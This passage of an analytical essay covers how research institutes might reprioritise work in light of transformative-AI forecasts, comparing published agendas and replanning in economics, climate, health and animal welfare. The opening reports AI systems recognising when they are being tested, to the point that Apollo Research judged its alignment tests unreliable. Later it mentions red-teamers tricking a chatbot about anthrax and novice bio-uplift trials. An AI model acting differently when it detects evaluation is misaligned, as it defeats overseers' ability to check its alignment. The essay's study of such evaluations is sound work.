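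They also want better tests, because some AI systems can now tell when somebody is testing them. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for signs of deception, found so much of this awareness in Claude 4.6, one of Anthropic's models, that it concluded its tests couldn't give reliable evidence of alignment.

Agreement among so many people is good evidence that these subjects deserve work, but much weaker evidence about the subjects that are missing. The contributors include people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei. The document's purpose is to identify research that competitors can safely cooperate on, and it excludes policy research. Such a group was unlikely to rank the design of a global halt near the top, even if some members privately wanted to.

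### An institute inside an AI company

Anthropic announced its own institute in March 2026. Campus Technology's *New Anthropic Institute to Study Risks and Economic Effects of Advanced AI* (2026) reports that the company expected much more dramatic advances within two years. The agenda Anthropic (2026) published in May covers the economy, new threats and resilience to them, how people and organisations change when they use AI, and AI that does research.

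Some of Anthropic's questions resemble MIRI's, although MIRI wants to halt the kind of work Anthropic does. Anthropic asks how to run a fire drill for an intelligence explosion, how to measure the speed of AI research, and whether governments or companies should have the power to slow it. MIRI's team also wants emergency plans for governments and AI projects.

The Anthropic Institute can see how AI changes work inside a leading AI company before outsiders can, and it promises to publish more of what it sees. But the company controls the data, as its redactions to METR's report showed. None of the agenda's four areas covers whether companies should build such AI systems, so somebody else has to study that.

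### Two earlier agendas

In 2024 the research organisation Convergence Analysis started a programme called AI Clarity, partly in response to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters and experts debated extinction risk for months without agreeing. Convergence planned to describe many scenarios, identify what distinguishes them, and look for strategies that reduce existential risk in all the plausible ones, rather than rely on better forecasts. It gave special attention to scenarios in which transformative AI arrives within ten years, which would leave society the least time to adapt. By April 2024 it had published its first posts and was writing two more, on short timelines and on what success might look like.

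This approach suits people who distrust their own beliefs about AI. But a strategy that works tolerably across all scenarios may do much less good than one that works very well in the most likely scenario.

The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, from about 2023, left even more open. The Oxford institute wanted research on catastrophes, on AI's effect on the long-term course of civilisation, and on whether digital minds matter morally. It was as interested in careful arguments against the risks as in arguments for them, and it asked whether AI risk deserved priority over other causes at all. It also asked whether people could leave the choice of AI's values to AI itself, or otherwise delay it. By 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse were assuming that fast progress was likely and asking what to do before it came.

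### Which beliefs lead to which subjects

| Agenda | Beliefs, including dates | Feared most | Put first | Meant for | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (MIRI) | Superhuman AI in the 2020s or 2030s; alignment may take decades; countries could agree to stop | AI takeover and extinction | Means to monitor and halt AI | US national security community, governance researchers | How to resume after a halt |
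| MacAskill and Moorhouse (Forethought) | AI matches human researchers within 20 years, perhaps 10; technology then advances a century in a decade | Several disasters, including seizure of power | New institutions, AI tools for decisions, limits on power | Companies and governments | Most work on takeover |
| AI Security Institute | No date; governments need technical evidence | Severe harm and threats to national security | Tests of dangerous abilities, safeguards | UK and other governments, AI developers | Coups, AI welfare |
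| Bengio and colleagues | No date for transformative AI; a major biological attack using AI possible within months or years | Misuse and loss of control | Testing, safer design, control, resilience | Research funders, developers, policymakers | Policy research |
| Anthropic | Dramatic advances within two years; AI may speed up AI research | No single outcome | Effects on work and security, automated AI research | The public, governments, Anthropic itself | Whether to build such AI |
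| Convergence Analysis | Transformative AI possible within 10 years; forecasts may never converge | Existential catastrophe | Scenarios, and strategies that suit many of them | Policymakers, safety researchers, funders | Experiments on AI systems |
| Global Priorities Institute | Transformative AI plausible within decades; size of the risk unsettled | Extinction, disempowerment, dictatorship | Threat models, lasting effects, digital minds | Not stated | Any order of urgency |

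A lot of this table reflects beliefs about how hard alignment is. If alignment will take decades, a halt is the obvious thing to work on. If researchers could solve it in the time available, the technical agendas make more sense. People who expect alignment to go well, or who think enough others are working on it, will look at the problems that would remain.

Takeoff speed mainly affects how much people can learn from mistakes. In a slow takeoff, AISI can find a fault in one system and the developer can fix it in the next. In a fast one, several generations of AI might arrive before a regulator responds to the first, so new institutions will be useful only if people build them beforehand. An institute that expects governments to do nothing in either case should drop treaty design and work on what companies and hospitals can do on their own.

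People who fear different dangers may also recommend opposite policies on the same subject. MacAskill and Moorhouse want many parties, within and across countries, to keep access to frontier AI, so that nobody can use it to dominate everyone else. MIRI's team wants to limit the spread of powerful AI, because each additional developer could misuse it or lose control of it. The same conflict appears in the team's own ratings, which give a US National Project a low risk of misuse but a high risk of lock-in. I doubt an institute can do useful work on access to AI without deciding which of these dangers is worse, or at least finding arrangements that reduce both.

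People with very different beliefs all want to study how far AI companies have automated their own research. Bengio and colleagues want ways to measure this and to keep outside authorities informed. Anthropic wants to know whether such measures could give early warning. MIRI's team asks how a national project could recognise that its strategy had become too dangerous. A director who is unsure of her beliefs could reasonably start with this subject, though more people will be working on it than on most others.

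### Importance, tractability, neglect and comparative advantage

A common way to compare subjects is to multiply their importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is how much good solving the problem would do, tractability is how much of the problem a given percentage increase in work would solve, and neglectedness is the percentage increase that one more researcher represents. One more researcher adds 2% to a subject with 50 people and 0.1% to a subject with 1,000, so the more crowded subject would have to be 20 times as important, or 20 times as tractable, for that person to do as much good there.

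Tractability can differ between parts of the same subject. Bengio and colleagues consider the science for preventing AI-generated images of child abuse comparatively mature, and think the main obstacles are a lack of common standards and adoption. So although the cause is very important, a good study of why companies don't use the existing detection methods could add much more than another method, which might add little.

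These three factors describe the subject, but the director also needs to consider her institute's comparative advantage. This is the work for which it gives up less other work than other organizations would, even if they do that work better. Suppose her institute can produce either four policy papers a year or one study that tests AI systems, and a technical laboratory can produce five of either. If both divide their time equally, together they produce 4.5 papers and 3 studies. If the institute writes only papers and the laboratory spends a tenth of its time on them, they produce 4.5 papers and 4.5 studies. The institute should therefore write papers, even though the laboratory is better at both.

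The published agendas give some guidance about who should work on which questions. MIRI's team marks which questions suit people inside the US government, which suit AI developers, and which nobody can yet make progress on. AISI has security partners and works with the companies that build frontier models. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts there trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. That project would be a poor fit for a policy institute with no security staff. An independent institute has less access, but it can recommend limits on companies and governments without either's approval.

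### Three areas for the example institute

The director's timing test already covers importance and tractability, because she included both in the stakes, but it doesn't account for other people's work or her own staff. To adjust for these, she takes the lower set of values from that test, where AI overtakes nearly all early work, and multiplies each by two more guesses. The first is the share of a year's value that remains after allowing for what others are doing. The second is how much her staff would achieve compared with a typical researcher in the field. She also adds two subjects from the Singapore list.

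| Subject (all numbers illustrative) | Value from timing test | Left after others' work | Staff compared with typical researcher | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on power when AI does officials' work | 1.52 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.52 |
| Rules for companies that automate AI research | 1.80 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.44 |
| Records of how offices work before AI changes them | 1.00 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.20 |
| Ways to verify a pause in AI development | 2.11 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.84 |
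| Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | 2.50 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Tests for AI systems that recognise tests | 4.00 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.20 |

The top three become her areas. The subject that looked most valuable before the adjustments comes last because her staff can't do it and other people can. The office records move up because her researchers who run long studies already know how to do fieldwork and have contacts in the firms. Their score drops a little because Anthropic plans monthly surveys about AI's effects on people's work, but a survey can't replace months of watching an office. Funding may also be easier to find than she expects, since Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) commits $200 million to outside research on preparing for AI's economic effects.

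The list excludes AI suffering and space because they scored lowest on the timing test and the short projects she planned on them don't need a permanent team.

Suppose she concludes, like MIRI's team, that alignment will take decades. She doubles the stakes of verifying a pause, which raises its score to 1.69. She also halves the stakes of rules for automated AI research, because making companies find problems does less good if nobody can fix them, and that score falls to 0.72. Verifying a pause replaces those rules on her list, and the other two areas stay. She would still leave monitoring chips to engineers. Her policy writers could work on who should have authority to order a halt, what would justify one, and how governments should respond in the first days of an emergency.

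Hiring could also change the ranking. If she replaced two departing researchers with people who understand data centres, and this raised her staff's rating on verification from 0.4 to 0.7, verification would score 1.48 on her original beliefs. It would then come second, and the office records would drop to fourth. The top scores differ by much less than the uncertainty in her guesses, so she should ask a few people in each field to check the two new columns before she moves anyone.

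She should also consider how the areas fit together. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about leaders who no longer need human soldiers and officials to carry out their orders. If some of the institute's fieldwork takes place in government offices, it could record how officials question, delay or refuse instructions today. The people working on checks on power would then know more about the checks that AI systems might remove, and the office records would be more valuable than the table suggests.

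## Replanning research in economics, climate, health and animal welfare

The example institute's three chosen areas all concern AI. Most institutes study something else and couldn't easily move their staff, donors and data to a new subject. If their directors believe the same forecasts, they still have to work out how transformative AI would affect a tuberculosis trial or a study of wages.

### Four questions for an existing project

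A director can ask four things about each project that her institute already runs:

- Does it pay off before transformative AI is likely?
- Will AI worsen the problem?
- Will AI make the solution cheap?
- Will choices made during the transition fix the outcome for a long time?

A project succeeds when it makes people or animals better off, which may be years after its last paper comes out. Once a researcher has estimated that date, she can discount the project's value by the chance that transformative AI arrives earlier, as the example institute did with its long studies. If AI will worsen the problem, the project may deserve more staff than it has. If AI will make the solution cheap, she can postpone the part of the work that AI would take over, but she should check that this is the part that costs the most.

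Research can be worth doing even if most of its benefits come after transformative AI arrives, as long as those benefits are likely to last through the transition. Research that improves a law, for example, may still benefit people after AI has changed nearly everything else, because a law can last for decades.

### Economics

Economists have probably done more replanning than researchers in the other three fields. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets out nine "Grand Challenges". According to a summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), its test of transformative AI is narrower than a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. AI has to raise the growth of total-factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) to at least three to five times its historical average, for example from 1% a year to at least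 3–5%.

The table paraphrases one question for each challenge, out of the 21 that *転換的なAIの経済学のための研究計画* (2025), a Japanese blog post, reproduces from the agenda.

| Challenge | One of its questions | What it adds to ordinary economics |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | What will be the main bottlenecks? | Energy or computing power may limit growth more than the supply of workers |
| Innovation | Which fields will AI affect most? | AI may do the research that drives growth |
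| Income distribution | What will happen to wages and employment? | Machines may do nearly all cognitive work |
| Decision-making power | Could a few companies or countries hold most economic power? | AI may collect the scattered local knowledge that has favoured markets over central planning |
| Geoeconomics | How will relations between countries change? | Countries that adopt AI early may gain military as well as economic power |
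| Information | Will truth or misinformation spread more easily? | AI produces information as well as distributing it |
| AI safety | How should society weigh economic benefits against catastrophic risks? | The possible costs include human extinction |
| Well-being | How can people keep a sense of worth if machines meet their needs? | Work may stop giving most people an income and an identity |
| Transition | How can societies prepare for sudden mass unemployment? | The route to the new economy matters as well as the destination |

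Labour economists usually study technologies that replace some jobs and create others. An early draft of the agenda, *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2024), starts from the possibility that no new jobs appear. If a machine can do a person's job, the wage for that job falls to what the machine costs. Suppose a translator earns $30 an hour and an AI system does the same work for $3. She could avoid a 90% pay cut by moving to a job that AI can't do, but AI may be able to do all the cognitive jobs she is qualified for. Unemployment insurance might not help her much, because governments designed it for people between jobs.

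The agenda changes growth economics in a similar way. Standard models predict much faster growth once machines can fully replace workers, so the important question becomes which other inputs would run short.

Economists disagree about how much AI will change the economy. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) contrasts models in which automation changes the pattern of growth with Acemoglu's much more modest estimates of near-term productivity gains, which he gets by adding up the tasks AI can do. Korinek and Suh describe paths to AGI along which wages rise, stagnate or collapse, so an institute that studied only the collapse would be relying on one of three possible outcomes.

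The four questions help put the nine challenges in order. Reform of unemployment insurance should come early, because legislators need years to pass it and people would need it as soon as jobs disappeared. Much of the theory about a world without work can probably wait. But researchers could now study why people often become happier when they retire and less happy when they lose their jobs, a puzzle that Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise. A two-year study could help governments design support for people whom AI displaces. The study would still be useful if AI never displaces many people, because people will go on retiring and losing jobs.

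A director also has to make sure that her staff are changing their research and not just the titles of their projects, since almost any study of wages can mention AI in its introduction. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a guide for economists choosing topics, suggests asking which risk the research addresses and how.

Some economists have already changed what they work on. In September 2025 the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US research organisation, held a conference at Stanford whose organisers asked the authors to assume that transformative AI exists. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, describe the sixteen resulting studies:

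- Restrepo finds that wages may converge on the cost of the computing power that could do the same work, and that labour's share of income then approaches zero.
- Korinek and Lockwood propose moving taxes from labour to consumption, and later taxing autonomous AI systems directly.
- Chad Jones calculates that society should probably spend more than 1% of GDP a year on reducing existential risk from AI, with a baseline estimate of about 16%.
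- Manning and Aguirre identify 7.2 million American workers, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, who are highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to adapt.

The assumption makes these studies useful for planning, but because of it, most of them are not evidence that such AI is coming. Manning and Aguirre's study depends least on the assumption, since a government could use their estimate to target retraining even if AI improved only slightly.

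Economists have also committed time and staff to the subject. Korinek writes in NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI* that he now focuses his research on AI's economic effects and on using AI to do economics. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has made transformative AI one of its research areas and created a full-time postdoctoral position to study it.

### Climate

One suggestion is that climate researchers put more weight on adaptation and on catastrophes that could happen in the next two decades, and less on cutting emissions. These catastrophes might include extreme weather on several continents at once or the collapse of the subpolar gyre, a system of currents in the North Atlantic.

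For climate research, the argument is mostly about timing. A heatwave warning system can save lives the summer after a city installs it, whereas a cut in emissions does most of its good decades later. Suppose one study will help cities prepare for heat by the end of 2031, and another will improve national power grids, with most of the benefits coming after 2038. On the example institute's averaged forecast, the heat study keeps 67% of its value and the grid study less than 47%. Before this discount, the grid study therefore has to be at least 1.4 times as valuable as the heat study to be the better choice. Plenty of emissions research could meet that standard, because a power grid affects far more people than one city's warning system.

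This calculation also assumes that work to cut emissions becomes worthless once transformative AI arrives. That would be true if AI made it cheap to remove carbon dioxide from the air, or if it killed everyone. In other futures, carbon dioxide emitted in 2030 will still be warming the planet long afterwards, so people will benefit from every tonne avoided.

AI also affects the climate problem itself. Data centres use a lot of electricity, and the power stations that companies build for them may run for decades. Research on supplying data centres with clean power would be useful early and influence a choice that is hard to reverse, so it does well on both timing and lock-in even though it is emissions work. AI may also help engineers design better batteries and reactors. But IFP, a US think tank, expects new clean energy projects to face almost endless vetoes from conservation groups, which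 better designs won't remove.

The suggestion therefore seems reasonable for choosing which projects to start next, but too weak to justify closing an emissions programme. It is advice, and doesn't describe anything a climate institute has done.

### Health

IFP explicitly argues for planning medical research around AI progress in the foreword to *The Launch Sequence*, its collection of proposals for preparing the world for advanced AI. It argues that AI won't solve the most important problems first if nobody can make much money from them. Its main example is a list of medical technologies by Jacob Trefethen, a global health grantmaker, that includes malaria vaccines and tuberculosis vaccines for adults. Together, these technologies would save about 3.6 million lives a year. All are achievable but probably won't be available within five years.

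A health director might be right to leave the early stage of vaccine research, the search for promising molecules, to AI, but somebody will still have to test the vaccine on people. Ben Jones, in another of the NBER conference studies, shows that physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption limit the speed of innovation even when AI intelligence is unlimited. If her institute does both the search and the testing, the director could postpone some of the search and keep the trial sites, which take years to set up and which even a vaccine designed by AI would need.

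IFP chose projects that companies are unlikely to do by default, that people can finish or fully set up by 2030, and that matter more because AI is advancing quickly. One proposal would give small biotechnology companies access to the US drug regulator's records of failed drugs. Another would build a database of a million peptides (short chains of amino acids) to train AI systems to find new antibiotics. Both would be useful well before transformative AI and would make later AI systems better at developing drugs.

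Acting too early can also waste money. IFP gives the example of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software is secure. Doing this for all critical infrastructure would be extremely expensive today, but improvements in AI could suddenly make it affordable. IFP therefore recommends measuring AI's progress and preparing to use it rapidly, for instance by speeding up how governments buy software. A health institute could similarly agree trial procedures with regulators before AI produces large numbers of candidate drugs. Regulators can move faster when a government treats the matter as urgent. For example, the US programme Operation Warp Speed helped produce a COVID-19 vaccine in nine months, which IFP puts at more than ten times the normal speed.

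AI could make some health problems worse, above all by helping terrorists engineer a virus. IFP wants governments to screen orders for synthetic DNA, monitor wastewater for new pathogens and prepare to distribute protective equipment. It also wants faster development of far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that kills airborne germs, although it expects deployment to be slow. Someone who expects transformative AI very soon would probably leave far-UVC to others and work on early warning.

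Nearly all of these are still recommendations, and IFP is looking for people to carry them out. IFP points to two nonprofits, Arc Institute and FutureHouse, that have invested heavily in shared infrastructure and team science. Arc has released Evo 2, an AI model that can identify disease-causing mutations in human genes. But an institute can reorganise to use AI without believing any forecast about transformative AI, so these examples are weaker evidence of replanning than they seem.

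### Animal welfare

The advice to animal advocates is more drastic. *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* is an essay by an advocate who has moved into AI safety and related work, and who considers carrying on as usual clearly wrong for anyone who thinks such AI may come within a few years. It describes six alternatives:

- get results sooner
- predict how AI will change farming and prepare for it
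- build up money and skills for later
- make AI systems, or the people who control them, care more about animals
- work on the welfare of AI systems that might be sentient
- work on making AI safe for all sentient beings

Anyone who chooses quick results should count only the good a project does before transformative AI arrives. Many campaigns to make companies treat animals better take three to five years to have an effect, so even those with a good record may be too slow. A supermarket's promise to sell only cage-free eggs may also mean little if AI transforms the economy and the supermarket no longer exists. The essay's example of faster work is the Shrimp Welfare Project, which helps farmers adopt more humane methods of slaughter.

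Cultivated meat, grown from animal cells, shows how the other questions can change a research programme. AI might make it much cheaper than ordinary meat within a few years. Research on persuading people to eat less meat would then become less valuable, and research on legal and religious barriers to cultivated meat more valuable. The essay cites a warning that an EU-wide ban could last for decades. Preventing such a ban is a good example of work that affects the period after transformative AI, because there is a specific reason to expect the outcome to last.

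AI could also make factory farms more efficient. *How could AI affect different animal advocacy interventions?* points out that advocates and the industry can use the same tools, so advocates have to look for places where they gain more. New companies that make alternatives to meat might adopt AI more easily than farms with expensive, inflexible buildings.

Advocates disagree mainly about whether to aim to help animals before or after the transition. The essay expresses the least optimism about quick results, because they could leave factory farming in place when transformative AI arrives, and abolishing it by then might affect animals for a very long time. More sceptical advocates think that nobody can predict most effects through such a large change, and that an effort to help animals afterwards could as easily harm them. For example, AI systems that lecture people about meat might provoke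 a backlash. The sceptics seem right to ask for a mechanism by which the work would help. Work against an EU ban has one, but a campaign to change opinions about farming in general may not.

Compassion in Machine Learning already creates synthetic training data to make AI models more sympathetic to animals, and Sentient Futures is working on tests of how models treat them. It is unclear whether either effort will influence the AI systems of 2030, because companies may train those systems quite differently.

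### The cost of abandoning proven work

A director who drops a project that works gives up its benefits, and the gains from dropping it depend on a forecast that may be wrong. If a year's neglect delayed every technology on Trefethen's list by a year, about 3.6 million people whom those technologies could have saved would die.

This objection is strongest for work that helps people every year, such as delivering existing vaccines. A short timeline is no reason to stop such work, since its benefits come long before the dates most forecasts give for transformative AI. The decision is harder for projects that are effective but take a long time to produce benefits.

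Suppose an animal welfare institute with 20 researchers is deciding in January 2027 whether to start a ten-year campaign to get hens out of cages. The campaign would achieve nothing for four years, then do 10 units of good a year from 2031 until companies' promises expire in 2046. The same staff could instead help farmers improve conditions immediately, which would do 4 units of good a year for ten years and have no lasting effect. Transformative AI would end the benefits of either project. The director estimates a 30% chance that it arrives at the end of 2030, a 55% chance that it arrives at the end of 2041, and a 15% chance that it never arrives.

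| Choice in January 2027 (all numbers illustrative) | AI arrives end of 2030 | AI arrives end of 2041 | Never | Expected good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start the ten-year campaign | 0 | 110 | 160 | 85 |
| Help farmers immediately | 16 | 40 | 40 | 33 |
| Continue a similar campaign that began in 2023 | 40 | 150 | 160 | 119 |

Starting the campaign is much better on these odds, although it achieves nothing if transformative AI arrives in 2030. She would then lose the 16 units that the quick work would have achieved, but she would lose 120 units if she chose the quick work and AI never became transformative.

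The quick work is better only if the chance of early arrival is above about 83%, assuming the other two cases keep their relative odds. The example institute's fast forecast puts the chance of transformative AI by the end of 2030 at roughly 65%, so even a director who believed only that forecast should start the campaign. But if the campaign did half as much good each year, the threshold would fall to 56%, and she should choose the quick work.

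The bottom row is for a director who is four years into such a campaign, and whose targets would break their promises if she stopped now. Continuing beats the quick work in all three cases. The choice depends on how long she still has to wait for the benefits, so a nearly finished project can be worth keeping even on a very short timeline.

She might also consider giving up both projects to influence how AI changes farming. Suppose success would be worth 2,000 units if transformative AI arrives, whether early or late, and nothing if it never does. With an 85% chance that it arrives, this work needs about a 5% chance of success to match the new campaign. If it also had a 2% chance of doing equal harm, it would need a 7% chance of success. Nobody has a track record that could show whether the chance is 7% or 1%, but she can check her estimate for the hen campaign against earlier campaigns.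 The objection is therefore much stronger against replacing proven work with speculative work than against replacing it with faster work of a similar kind.

Before she drops a slow project, she should ask whether it could produce some of its benefits earlier. Suppose the new campaign focused on companies that could change within two years, and did 8 units of good a year from 2029 instead of 10 from 2031. It would then do 16 units if AI arrived at the end of 2030, as much as the quick work, and 104 if it arrived at the end of 2041.

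## Choosing methods and ways of publishing when results age quickly

A project can finish years before transformative AI arrives and still come out too late if companies have already replaced the AI systems it studied. The director of the example institute therefore has to consider how long each finding will stay useful as well as how long it will take to produce.

### How quickly two findings aged

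Security experts worry that large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models, and the other 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups attempted tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, without being taught how. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%).

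The AI group did better on most of the tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.7 to 2.6.

The paper appeared on 18 February 2026, six months after the trial ended. One of its authors, writing for METR (2026), points out that companies launched four new frontier models while the trial was running. By publication, most of the models in the trial were nearly eight months old or older, and many people had already stopped using them. If the length of the software tasks that AI can do kept doubling every three and a half months, it grew about threefold between the end of the trial and publication, and almost fivefold from the start of the trial. Skill in laboratory biology may not grow at the same rate.

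Benchmarks can age just as badly. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of about 50 extremely hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best AI score was about 5% when the benchmark launched in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro later scored 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98% and describes the benchmark as saturated, which means it can no longer show which of the best models is better.

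The first and last scores come from slightly different tests, because Epoch published a corrected set in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If the same share of Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly in 2025, a score of 5% would have been about 9% on the remaining problems, so faulty problems explain very little of the rise.

The biology trial's tasks have aged better than the benchmark. Only about one participant in 17 completed the core tasks, so the same tasks could still measure a large improvement. Findings about people and institutions also usually last longer than findings about a particular model, so the result for participants without AI should hold up. Novices with a search engine will probably be about as good at laboratory work in 2028 as in 2025.

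### Studies that researchers can repeat

If a result will go out of date, researchers can plan from the start to repeat the study whenever important new models come out. They choose tasks that current models mostly fail, fix the scoring rules before seeing any results, and keep a comparison group that works without AI. Most of the money goes on one-time costs, such as designing the tasks and getting ethical approval.

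The biology trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. The METR author thinks later trials could be quicker and that adding another model would be straightforward once a trial has its participants. The proposal is to run such trials twice a year, or to run one continuously and recruit new participants as companies release new models. Between trials, companies would keep using benchmarks. This works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release. It can't do that for a model anyone can download, so a trial that finds a danger six months after release would come too late.

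Repeating a study can also become harder as AI improves. In early 2025 METR found that experienced software developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. It started a new version of the experiment that August, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For developers who had taken part before, METR (2026) now estimates that AI cut the time by 18%, with a range from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. METR considers this estimate unreliable. Some developers declined to take part because they would have to do half their tasks without AI, and 30–50% of those who did take part held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The missing developers and tasks were probably those that AI helped most, so the true speed-up is likely larger.

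METR may try shorter experiments with higher pay, or give everyone the same tasks. An institute that wants a comparison group should collect its data soon, while people willing to work without AI are still easy to find.

Cutting the number of participants is a worse way to save time. The AI developer Reflection compared its model Beam with another model, Kimi K3, by asking novices to write plans for reconstructing a virus with one of the two models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes ten participants in each group. One person with Kimi scored 56 points, about 85% of that group's total, so the other nine scored about ten points between them. Without that person, Kimi would have looked almost useless. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier trials in real laboratories that were no larger, one with eight participants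 and another with ten.

The trial's 153 participants were too few to reliably detect a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Only nine people completed the tasks, and two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the nonprofit that ran the trial, describes the overall results as a positive trend that was not statistically significant. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

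### Planning for AI that arrives in today's conditions

Many questions about AI policy don't need an experiment, and *AI strategy nearcasting* (Karnofsky, 2022) proposed a method for some of them. It was meant to help funders decide what to do when an action could help if AI develops one way but do harm if it develops another. Predicting how AI will develop is very hard when the events may be decades away. A nearcast avoids some of this difficulty by assuming that transformative AI arrives in a world much like today's.

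The researcher starts with companies, laws and technical methods that exist now, and supposes that one company is about to build transformative AI. She then works out what that company, its rivals and the government should do, month by month, and notes what they would need but not have. In a follow-up post, Karnofsky imagined a company called Magma that could build such AI within about a year using 2022 training methods. He asked how it might make the system safe in the time it had.

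A nearcast for the example institute might begin with a company announcing in June 2027 that AI systems do most of its research. The institute could then ask which regulator would hear about it first, whether that regulator could legally demand to see anything, and whether it employs anyone who could understand what it was shown. A policy writer could find out much of this in a few weeks by phoning people.

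One reader of Karnofsky's post disliked the name "nearcasting" because it borrows from *nowcasting*, which has a record of success and quick feedback that AI strategy lacks. This seems fair. A nearcast can also become dated nearly as fast as a benchmark. Karnofsky published his three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so a government that relied on it in 2026 would be assuming that the public had barely heard of chatbots. The writer of a nearcast should list the present-day facts that her conclusions depend on and review the list every six months.

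### Scenario exercises

Unlike a nearcast, which follows one set of assumptions, scenario planning compares several. Convergence Analysis wanted strategies that work in all plausible scenarios. It planned to start with scenarios others had published and sort them by whether they end in catastrophe. It would then combine their features into new scenarios and look for moments when someone could still change the outcome.

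An institute can do part of this with role-playing exercises. One person plays the head of an AI company, others play ministers or rival governments, and an organiser tells them what has happened since the last round. The AI Futures Project ran such exercises while writing *AI 2027*. They are quick to prepare and can show that two agencies each expect the other to act.

A vivid exercise can mislead because it feels like evidence about the future. If four out of five exercises end in a war, that mostly reflects the organiser's rules and who took part. The organiser should record the gaps that players found, which others can check afterwards, and ignore how often each ending occurred.

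### Forecasts that somebody will check

Structured forecasting produces numbers that people can score later. The organiser first writes a question with a definite answer and date. Defining its terms usually takes longer than making the forecasts. Each forecaster answers separately, reads the others' reasons, and may then revise their answer. The organiser averages the results.

Forecasts are especially useful when made before an experiment. Experts and superforecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks in the biology trial, so they expected AI to add 15 percentage points. It added none. Because they had recorded their forecasts beforehand, none of them could claim to have expected this result, and according to the METR piece, several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat.

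In mathematics, forecasters expected too little of AI. In a May 2026 copy of Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31*, traders betting play money gave AI only a 4% chance of scoring 90% or more by the end of 2026. They thought a score between 60% and 80% was most likely. About four months later, Astra passed 90%. Since people had expected too much of AI in the laboratory, adjusting all forecasts in the same direction would not correct both errors. An institute that uses forecasts should record their errors by subject.

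### Plans that hold up if the forecast is wrong

Sometimes forecasts are so uncertain that a director would rather not rely on them. RAND, an American research organisation, developed methods for such cases, and water agencies in the American West have used them to plan for an uncertain climate. Researchers list several policies and several futures, and estimate how well each policy would do in each future. A policy's regret in a given future is the gap between its score and the best score in that future. A policy whose largest regret is small does nearly as well as the best policy on the list in every future considered.

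The table applies this to three rules for companies that automate AI research. The scores are out of ten.

| Rule (all numbers illustrative) | Slow progress | Fast progress | Inspectors leak secrets to a rival | Worst regret, first two futures | Worst regret, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies publish safety reports | 8 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Outside inspectors check the reports | 7 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
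| Companies need a licence first | 3 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Inspectors are the best choice if the analyst considers only the speed of progress, but licences are best if she adds a future in which inspectors leak secrets. The method does not use probabilities, so adding that future changes the result even if she thinks a leak has only a 1% chance of happening. Whoever draws up the list of futures therefore has a lot of influence over the result.

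The table is more useful for improving a policy than for choosing one. If inspectors had to work on the company's own computers and could take no files away, leaks would be less damaging and the second rule might do well in all three futures. The institute could recommend this restriction without deciding how fast AI will progress.

### Slow work that is worth keeping

Quick methods would have given a misleading picture of how useful AI is in biology. Leading experts averaged 22% on a virology troubleshooting test, while recent models scored between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. A researcher with only those scores could reasonably have expected AI to help novices a great deal. The trial took much longer, but it showed that the mid-2025 models helped them much less than that in practice. Some questions need slow physical experiments, even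 when these are inconvenient for a research plan.

The trial's records have also remained useful. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* describes a later analysis, by RAND and the nonprofit SecureBio, of the conversations between participants and models. The models often gave incorrect advice, so the novices' lack of practical skill wasn't the only obstacle. The trial wasn't designed to answer this question, and the analysts could study it only because they had the saved conversations.

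A slow study is also worth keeping if later researchers couldn't repeat it. The institute's clearest example is records of how offices work before AI changes them. The same applies to surveys that ask the same people the same questions for years, because nobody can go back and fill in missing years.

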